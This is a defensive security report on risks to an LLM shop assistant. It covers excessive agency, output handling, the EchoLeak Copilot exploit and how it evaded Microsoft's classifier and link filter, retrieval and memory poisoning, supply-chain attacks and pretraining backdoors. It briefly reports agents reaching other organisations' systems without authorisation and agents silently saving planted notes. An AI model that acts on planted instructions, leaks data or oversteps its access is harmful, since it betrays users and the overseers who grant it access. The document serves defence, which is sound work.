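OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces this kind of damage to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Excessive functionality often comes from ready-made tools. A developer who wants an assistant to read documents may install an extension that can also change and delete them, or may try out a tool and forget to remove it. The most extreme tools run any command the model writes. OWASP recommends replacing them with tools that do one job, such as writing a file.

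A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. The shop's order lookup only needs to read records, so its database account shouldn't be able to change or delete them. The account also has too much access if it can read everyone's orders while serving one customer. Excessive autonomy means the application carries out a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming it.

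One of OWASP's examples involves excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. A personal assistant summarises incoming email, but its mail extension can also send messages. A hostile email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with an extension that only reads mail, with a login that permits only reading, or by making the user press "send" on every message. The first two are probably better, since they work even when the user is not paying attention.

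OWASP also advises developers to have the system behind each tool, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. Limiting the rate of actions doesn't prevent misuse, but it gives staff time to notice it. If the shop's payment system refunds at most $1,000 a day, an attacker would need well over a year to reach $450,000.

A model can also cause damage without an attacker, through an ordinary malfunction such as inventing an order number. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own agents had reached other organisations' systems without authorisation.

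Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This edition was the first to use incident data, from 6,639 classified records. But ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that a vote of practitioners still counted for three-quarters of the ranking. The rise may therefore reflect practitioners' worries more than recorded harm, although Michael Bargury of Zenity says in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

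Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that an agent with less freedom is less able to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew each time. He is right that nobody can review every sequence of actions beforehand, but a check in the refund tool doesn't require such a review. It blocks a refund on someone else's order regardless of what led to the request.

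### No more privilege than the person who wrote the text

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The shop wouldn't let a stranger operate its refund system, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X.

This rule is so demanding that the model could not look up Anna's kettle order to answer her question. The context contains her message and Carl's email, and each may see their own orders but not the other's. While the model is reading text from both, it should be able to use only information that both may see, which is the public help pages.

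The easiest solution is to leave the mailbox out of the search. Staff can copy useful answers from old emails into the help pages, so the assistant reads only what Anna and the shop have written. If the shop needs the mailbox, a separate model without access to tools can read the emails.

### Treating output as a stranger's text

Because strangers' text can influence a model's output, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to check its output before passing it to other software.

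If Carl's email leads the assistant to include a script in a plain-text reply to Anna, encoding the reply stops the cross-site scripting, as it would on any site. But many chat pages also display formatting, which models usually write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The page has to turn Markdown into HTML, so it should convert only a short list of harmless elements and encode everything else.

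If the model supplies only a value for a database query, such as an order number, a parameterised query prevents that value from changing the command. Some services let the model write the whole query, so that staff can question a database in plain English. Parameters are little help there, because the developer hasn't written the command in advance. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks for a query that deletes every table. A service that lets the model write queries should use a read-only database account that can access only the records the current user is allowed to see.

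Images can leak data without any script. When a web page contains an image's URL, the browser normally requests the image without waiting for a click. A misled model can write an image URL that points to the attacker's server and ends with part of the context, such as Anna's home address. The request delivers the data even if the server never returns an image. A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it.

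The shop's chat page can refuse to display images in replies. If the page needs some images, the shop can use a content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load images and other material. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon dealt with a leak in Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, by no longer making links clickable.

Output can also cause trouble in a terminal, the text window where developers and administrators type commands. Terminals treat certain sequences of characters as instructions to move the cursor, change the colour of text or erase a line. If the model's logged output contains such sequences, an administrator who opens the log in a terminal may see something different from what it contains. For example, the line that records Carl's refund could vanish from the screen. The application should remove control characters from the output before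 printing or logging it.

ReversingLabs reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list extended this category to cover terminal sequences and programs that fetch links automatically. The category still fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, says it fell because other risks became more urgent, not because output became safer.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it. The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), didn't require the victim to click anything, but the victim did have to ask Copilot a question.

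*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the vulnerability. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers got an email past it by wording their instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioning AI.

Copilot's search then had to find the email, so the researchers made it long and divided it into sections disguised as guides to subjects such as leave of absence and onboarding. Each section repeated the instructions. If an employee asked about any of these subjects, the search was likely to bring one of the sections into Copilot's context, along with internal documents.

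The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in the context and add it to a web address. Copilot could read this information because the employee was entitled to see it, so an ordinary access check would have allowed it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which is the confused deputy problem Hardy described.

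Microsoft also removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies. But Markdown has a second way to write a link, with the address on a separate line, and the filter missed links written that way. An attacker could then steal data if the employee clicked the link. The filter also missed images written that way, so the researchers used an image, which the browser requested automatically.

The content security policy blocked that request because the attacker's server wasn't on its list of allowed sites. The list included Microsoft's services, so the researchers first tried SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but this worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the stolen data arrived as part of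 the address. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, classify this last step as server-side request forgery. The email also included an instruction to its recipient, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes a CISA assessment, dated 14 June 2025, that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft's statement is probably the better evidence, because stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service and it was well placed to look for traces, though outsiders can't repeat that search.

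The repair took five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said the delay was partly because Microsoft had to bring in the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

The discoverers' two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as he knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. Both may be right, because Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added such options. Ignoring external emails stops the attack at its first step, but it also prevents Copilot from answering a question about what a supplier emailed last week.

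Researchers found similar flaws in Copilot before and after EchoLeak. In February 2024, a phishing email could make Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters, according to *Trust No AI*. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

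In EchoLeak, the classifier and the link filter both had to detect hostile content, and the researchers found a form that neither detected. A chat page that never displays images or links from the assistant's replies doesn't depend on such detection. The kitchen shop can probably adopt this restriction more easily than Microsoft can, because its assistant only needs to link to the shop's own help pages, and the application can add those links itself.

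### Six ways to keep outside text from choosing the action

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with today's models. It proposes restricting each agent so that any untrusted text it reads cannot trigger a harmful action. The table applies the paper's six design patterns to the shop.

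| Pattern | How it works | At the shop | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | "Where's my kettle?" produces a link to the order page | Pick the wrong action, if the text is in the customer's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The plan is to look up Anna's order, search the emails and reply | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the wording of the reply |
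| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a very limited answer | Each email gets a yes or no for "is this about a cracked kettle?" | Get its own email sorted wrongly |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another without tools reads outside text and stores its results where the first can't read them | The second model summarises Carl's email, and ordinary code pastes the summary into the reply | Distort the summary |
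| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before anything reads outside text | The program looks up the order, has a second model read the emails, and replies | Distort the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | The model writes the reply from the order record alone | Influence the steps before the removal |

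The paper analyses a furniture retailer's chatbot that is much like the kitchen shop's assistant. The retailer's search covers only internal documents, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider injection through retrieved text unlikely and concentrate on customers' own messages. They suggest an action selector based on a list of approved requests, with context minimisation if the model has to tidy up a result. The main drawback is that the chatbot refuses reasonable requests that nobody thought to list. The kitchen shop can use the same design, but only after it removes the mailbox, which contains text from strangers, from the search.

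Planning in advance gives only partial protection, because hostile text can still affect how a model uses the tools its plan permits. Suppose an assistant for organising files commits to a plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files. Hostile text in one of the files could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public drive. The assessor therefore has to consider what the permitted tools could do together, as well as individually.

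### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code pattern. It separates the plan from the outside text, then tracks where every value came from and who may receive it. David C counts it among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

At the shop, a system of this kind could handle Anna's request as follows.

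1. A planning model reads Anna's message and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that looks up her kettle order, searches the help pages and emails, has the results summarised, refunds the order and sends a reply.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The lookup returns order 1182 and the price, $38. The software labels both values as coming from the order database and readable by Anna.
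3. The search returns a help page and Carl's email. The software labels the email as Carl's text, readable only by Carl and the staff.
4. A second model, which has no tools, summarises what the search found. The software gives the summary the restrictions of everything that went into it, so it counts as partly Carl's text and Anna may not read it.
5. Before the refund, the software applies a rule for that tool. The order number must come from the database record of the logged-in customer. Order 1182 passes.
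6. Before the reply, another rule requires that Anna may read everything in it. The software leaves out the summary and sends a reply based on her order.

Carl's hidden paragraph can still mislead the second model, which might write the order number for his whisk in the summary. But the planning model never reads the summary, and the program takes the order number for the refund from the database. Even a badly written program that took the number from the summary would fail at step 5, because the number's label would show where it came from.

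*SPA* (2026) divides such rules into two kinds. Confidentiality rules, like the one in step 6, limit who receives information. Integrity rules, like the one in step 5, keep untrustworthy information from influencing important actions. CaMeL's labels, which it calls capabilities, describe a piece of data, while Hardy's capabilities give a program the right to use a file.

The guarantee does not cover the whole task. CaMeL trusts the person making the request, so the program refunds Anna even if her kettle arrived in perfect condition. Hostile text can also change the content of a message the program was already going to send. In the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent emails today's schedule to the user's boss, and text planted in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it.

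The design also makes some work harder, because the planning model has to write the program before the agent has found anything. If Anna forwards a supplier's email and asks the assistant to follow its instructions, the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. An agent that answers questions from a database has a milder version of this problem. With a fixed plan, it can't try another query when the first results don't answer the question.

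*APPA* (2026) criticises systems that track information in this way because once an agent has read something untrustworthy, everything it does afterwards counts as untrustworthy, and the rules may block it from finishing the job. Developers then add workarounds, which can be fragile. APPA's own system lets the agent inspect untrustworthy text in a separate, confined run so that the main run remains trusted.

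The paper reports that with this system, utility (roughly the share of tasks completed) was between 64.2% and 91%, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. If the runs were independent, a true attack success rate of about 0.2% could still have produced no successes by chance. The result also applies only to the tested policies. A shop would have to write its own, and if they didn't restrict the refund tool, the system wouldn't stop a misled model from issuing refunds.

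OWASP has begun to turn this kind of advice into a common standard. In September 2026 it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to enforce limits while an agent runs.

### Human approval and habitual clicking

The shop could instead ask an employee to approve every refund. An attentive employee would stop many attacks, and OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions. It suggests putting the approval step in the tool or the system behind it, so that a misled model can't skip that step.

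Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A user may also be asked to approve a command they don't understand, or a draft email that contains stolen data in invisible characters. Reviewing a message by voice is even harder. *APPA* also warns of approval fatigue when every action needs a click.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when employees must review many harmless requests. Suppose the assistant proposes 60 refunds a day and one in 2,000 results from an attack. An employee who reviews them all would see a bad refund about once a month, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the shop requires approval only for unusual refunds, such as a second claim on the same order or a third from the same customer in a month, the employee might see three a day. If the bad refunds are among them, about one request in 100 would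 be bad, and the employee would have time to look at each.

A misled model could describe Carl's refund on the approval screen as a replacement for Anna's kettle, so ordinary code should fill in the screen from the order database, showing the customer's name, the item, the amount and any earlier refunds. The shop should also choose the approver based on the attack it wants to prevent. Anna would probably notice a request to refund someone else's whisk, but she shouldn't be the one to approve her own refund.

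Human approval is most useful for a small number of serious actions. It is a poor substitute for a check that code can make. An employee who has to confirm that each order belongs to the right customer will eventually miss a mismatch, whereas the refund tool can compare the two account numbers every time.

### Grading permissions and output

This report grades excessive permissions as altered. Web teams have long given each program only the access it needs, and the shop needs to do the same for its assistant. A developer can read the code of ordinary software to see when it uses its access, but nobody can do this for the assistant, because the text in its context influences which tool it calls. The shop therefore has to assume that an attacker may use any permission the assistant keeps, and the assistant needs some to do its job.

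Unsafe output is also an altered risk, but only narrowly. The risk is inherited when the page shows a reply as plain text, because encoding stops any script in it from running. It is also inherited for an order number in a parameterised query, and for a log once the application has removed the control characters. These ordinary fixes are not enough when the service depends on richer output, such as links to outside sites or database queries that the model writes itself. The developer then has to permit some of what an attacker would want to use, and can't list in advance everything the model might write. If the shop's assistant needs only plain text and links that the application adds, the shop can keep this risk inherited.

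## Tampered documents, memory, models and packages

Checks in the shop's tools limit what a misled model can do in one conversation, but some attacks last longer because they change something the service keeps and reuses. A planted document stays until someone removes it, and a false note in an assistant's memory can outlast the email it came from. A tampered package or model file keeps running until the shop replaces it, and bad training data affects a model for as long as anyone uses it. The assessor can check for these in that order, which runs roughly from easiest to hardest to repair.

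Poisoning means planting content in retrieved documents, memory or training data to change a model's later behaviour. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications ranks supply-chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector weaknesses ninth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Each is one place lower than in 2025.

### Documents planted for the search to find

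Many retrieval systems search by meaning. A small model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. The shop keeps the vectors in a database called a vector store. When Anna asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the application finds the texts with the most similar vectors and adds them to the context.

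If each text were represented by only two numbers, Anna's question about where to return an unused pan might become (0.8, 0.6), the help page on returns (0.6, 0.8) and the page on opening hours (0, 1). One common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The returns page scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the opening-hours page scores 0.6, so the search picks the returns page.

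Carl can get his email a high score, so that the search is likely to pick it, by starting with the question itself: "Where do I send a pan I want to return?" He then writes that the returns address changed in May, and gives his own. If the model gives Anna this address, she posts her pan to Carl. This differs from prompt injection because the email contains a false statement rather than an instruction to the model.

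*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks with this two-part structure. In one experiment, the researchers added five texts for each targeted question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions, although the attacker could not read the collection or query the search system or the model. The genuine texts gave little protection because the model receives only the few closest matches to each question.

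*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated the attack on two sets of 100 questions and got lower figures. Without a defence, five planted passages per question led the model to endorse the false answer to 59 questions in one set and 77 in the other. With one passage per question, the figures were 42 and 35. A trust-based defence reduced all four figures to between 2 and 11. A defence in the prompt did much worse, and with one planted passage the model endorsed more false answers than with no defence.

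An attacker can also use the same planted text against several questions. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% using 100 planted texts against a set of 2,000 questions.

Planted texts are hard to recognise. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), attackers often present false statements as corrections or recent updates, so they look like honest updates. Reviewing documents one at a time can also miss attacks that are split across documents. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), one planted document did nothing until the search also returned a second one that triggered it. This attack worked in 7 of 15 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 on Llama 4, so the choice of model matters, though 15 scenarios are too few for a precise comparison.

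The shop should store with each vector a record of who wrote the text and when. The application can then prefer staff pages to emails, and if Carl's email turns out to be false, the shop can find and delete everything else he sent. It has to delete the vectors and any copies of the text in the search system as well as the original emails. The assessor can test deletion by planting a harmless false fact about an invented product, asking the assistant about it, deleting the document and asking again.

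If only staff can write the documents, ordinary access control keeps Carl's text out, and the risk is inherited. The risk is altered for a service that has to answer from customers' emails or the open web, because it can't exclude text written by strangers.

### Documents that belong to someone else

The kitchen shop might rent its assistant from a software company that also serves a garden-furniture shop and keeps both shops' documents in one vector store. Similarity depends on the text, regardless of who owns it, so a question about a cracked delivery may match the other shop's emails best, and the assistant would quote them to Anna. A text planted by one shop's customer could also change the other shop's answers.

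Each vector needs a label identifying its owner, and every search must include only vectors with the right label. The application should take this label from the login, because a manipulated model could supply the wrong one. It should also filter by label before ranking the results. If it takes the five closest texts first and then removes other owners' texts, it may have none left, and a developer might drop the filter to get answers back. A separate store for each business costs more but doesn't depend on developers adding the filter to every query.

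Missing separation has already appeared in a related product, Amazon's starter toolkit for building agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the toolkit automatically created permissions so broad that any agent could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same cloud account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the findings in April 2026. Amazon replied that nobody should use these permissions in a live system. Because the agents shared an account, the finding doesn't show that one Amazon customer could reach another's data.

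An assessor can test the shop's store in the same way as the chat database, by saving a made-up phrase under one customer's account and searching for it from another's. This risk is inherited from ordinary web services, because a correct access check removes it.

### Notes that outlast a conversation

A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If the shop wants its assistant to remember that Anna has an induction hob, the application has to save a note and add it to the context of her later conversations. Some systems give the model a memory tool and let it decide what to save.

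Outside text can then influence what the model saves. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to summarise a page of kettle reviews, and the page contains a hidden instruction to remember that she trusts the site's advice. The model saves this as a note. A month later she asks which kettle to buy, the application adds the note to the context, and the model recommends a kettle the site sells. The page is no longer involved, and the note looks like something Anna said herself. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates this kind of attack, using indirect prompt injection to poison an agent's long-term memory.

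Companies are already trying this on the public. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt the company has written. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also contained hidden instructions to remember the company. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, it identified 50 distinct examples from 31 companies, including some in finance and health. In a demonstration, the assistant saved the website in its memory as a trusted source. The 50 examples are attempts, so they don't show how many people's assistants stored such a memory or gave worse advice because of it.

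Stealthier versions work in experiments. *InjecMEM* (2026) needed one interaction to plant a memory that steered later answers. One part of the planted text made the system retrieve it and another controlled the answer, much like Zou and colleagues' documents. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested whether a personal agent would read an email, save something from it without telling the user and act on that in a later session. This happened with every model and agent framework tested. Instructions in the prompt, filters on the memory and labels on outside content all made it less common, but none eliminated it.

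The kitchen shop may not need free-form memory. It could offer a settings page where Anna picks her type of hob from a list. A stranger's sentence couldn't be saved there, so the risk would be inherited. An assistant that writes its own notes should at least show each one to the user, record which conversation and document it came from, and delete it after a set time. It could also refuse to save anything while the context contains outside text, though it would then forget some useful things. With free-form notes the risk is altered, because ordinary controls make a false note easier to find and remove but can't ensure that the model saves only true ones.

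### The LiteLLM packages

A tampered software package can do more damage than a false note because it runs as code. LiteLLM, the gateway whose login bypass attackers exploited, is also a package on PyPI, the public registry developers use to install Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this exposed a token, which the attackers used to publish releases as if they were the developers.

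The malware collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to the attackers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* lists cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file, according to OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2*. In version 1.82.8, it was in a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts, according to *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026). A program on the same Python installation could therefore trigger it without using LiteLLM.

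PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. It infers from these figures that 40–50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times a day.

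People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were unaffected. The image's package list names exact versions, according to the developers' notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

The shop can get the same protection from a lock file, which records each package's exact version and a hash, a short value calculated from the package file's contents. The installer rejects any package file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only versions, so its output isn't a true lock file.

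A lock file doesn't help when the shop chooses to update to a bad version. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, as well as the malicious releases of another package, telnyx, which were available for 3 hours 42 minutes a few days later. But a cooldown can also delay security fixes, and attackers exploited LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw within days of its publication. Security fixes therefore need an exception, which some update tools already make by default.

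A shop that installed either version should replace every credential on the affected machine. In this campaign, attackers used stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages.

Tampered packages are an inherited risk, since any website could have installed one and the same lock file stops unreviewed code from arriving on its own. But with or without a model, no ordinary practice guarantees that a release the shop deliberately adopts has not been tampered with. Malware that stayed hidden for a month, for example, would outlast a three-day cooldown.

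### Packages that models invent

Developers often ask a model for code and install the packages it names, but some of those packages don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of the nonexistent packages in their answers, and registers malicious packages under those names. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and follows it installs the attacker's code.

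A study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 found that 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open models referred to packages that did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same set of questions to five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
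|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which corrects earlier figures that were about a fifth too high. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer much worse than the others. All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

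How often models invent packages depends a lot on the questions. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when six models answered 189 realistic programming tasks. In Churilov's tests, models also invented fewer packages when the questions came from the programming site Stack Overflow than when a model had written them. Small models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that one DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named across four programming languages.

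Attackers don't seem to have exploited many of these names. Of the 2,282 names Churilov counted as invented, 25 (1.1%) had owners about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some owners may be researchers who registered names to keep attackers away. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names get registered, about one answer in 3,300 would name a package that someone later registered. The true rate could be higher if attackers pick the names models repeat most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

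Checking that a package exists is a poor defence because attackers can register the names that models invent. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small models running on a developer's own machine already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. The shop should let developers and coding agents install only packages on an approved list, with a person reviewing additions. This list works whatever name the model invents, so the risk is inherited from ordinary web services even though its cause is new.

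### Model files and tools

If the shop downloads an open model to sort its emails, it gets files of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some file formats can hold more than numbers. Python's pickle format, common in older model files, stores steps for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. One kind of step calls a function by name, and an attacker can make it call a function that runs system commands. The commands run when the program loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

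The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no executable steps. The shop should accept only formats like this one and convert any others on an isolated machine. It should also run scripts that come with a model only after someone has reviewed them, because they can be harmful even when the weights file is safe. The risk is inherited, because web developers have long dealt with the same weakness, called insecure deserialisation, and a format without executable steps removes it.

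Tools from other companies can cause harm through both code and text. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool from an outside tool server. If the tool runs on the shop's machine, it may be able to read files there, as any malicious package could. Even if it runs elsewhere, its description goes into the hidden context. That description could contain an instruction to include the customer's full conversation with every tracking request. If the model followed it, the tool's owner would receive the conversation through normal use of the tool.

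The owner can also change the description after the shop has approved it. The shop should save the approved description, compare it with the current one at each connection and block the tool if they differ. It should run local tools in an isolated environment and use its own code to check what each request contains. For example, a tracking request needs only a parcel number. The risk is altered because the usual review of outside software, though still necessary, doesn't cover text that a model may follow, including the results a tool returns later.

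### Training data

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish text there to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, run at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a measure of size) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the normal ones. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

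The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models.

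The experiment tested only a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. It doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a hidden command to leak data, which would be much worse, or what happens in models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, in which a developer turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic thinks is a bigger obstacle than writing them.

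In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that certain file paths go with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

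When a file path in the user's request contained a particular company's name, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests. The rate had been low before post-training because the raw model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses. The first stage of post-training taught it this format and raised the rate to 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it. Paths containing the company's name could occur naturally on its machines, so an attacker would not need access to the machines.

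That result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. A test with 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, succeeded only 1.4% of the time. It used a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, which had succeeded 20.0% of the time in a comparable run with the full amount of poison. So the small number of documents used in the 2025 study shouldn't be assumed to be enough to cause harmful actions. But the success rate rose steeply with model size, and nobody has published a similar test on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

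Studies differ on whether clean training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, deactivated a backdoor planted earlier in post-training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an agent's backdoor from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one, and further training by trial and error didn't reduce it any more. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time after both stages. The result seems to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor and on the later training, so a developer can't assume that training has removed it.

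The shop can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and it is unlikely to find a backdoor by testing if it doesn't know the trigger. Its best protection is to limit what the model can do and check each action, as recommended for prompt injection. Poisoned training data is a new risk because no ordinary fix lets a developer find and remove a learned behaviour with any certainty.

### What a signature proves

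A publisher can sign a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If the shop downloads a signed model from an untrusted mirror site, checking the signature will reveal any change.

But if the developer of an open model unknowingly trains it on poisoned text that plants a backdoor, and then signs it, the signature is valid because the file is exactly what the developer published. Ordinary quality tests may not reveal the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

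The LiteLLM attack shows a similar limit for packages. The attackers published through the developers' own account, so a correct hash would have proved only that the download matched the malicious release. A record of how a package was built is more informative. PyPI can now attach a signed statement that a release came from the project's usual build system, and a release without one should make users suspicious. This statement would not have helped if the attackers had put their code into the source code that the system builds from.

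| Defence | What it deals with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes made after the publisher signed the file | Anything harmful already in the file, and theft of the signing key |
| Safe file format | Commands that run when a program loads a model | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
| Source record | Finding everything that came from a bad source | Harmful content from a trusted source |
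| Deletion | Planted documents, false notes and bad packages | Stolen secrets, and whatever a model has already learned |
| Further training on clean data | Some backdoors | Backdoors that survive it |
| Retraining from the start | Learned behaviour, if the developer has found all the poison | Poison that nobody has found, at a very high cost |

The shop can do everything in the first four rows itself, at least for the files and texts it controls. Retraining a commercial model is up to its provider, so the shop should choose a replacement model in advance and test its assistant with it.

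## Stolen access and runaway cost

The kitchen shop's gateway holds keys for several companies' models, and each company bills the shop for every request made with its key. Anyone who copies a key can use that company's models from anywhere, at the shop's expense, until someone cancels the key. This is called stolen model access, or LLMjacking, a name the cloud-security company Sysdig coined in May 2024.

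A customer without a key can also run up the bill by sending the assistant requests that need an unusual amount of work. The assessor should therefore find out who can spend the shop's money on models, and how much each person could spend before something stopped them.

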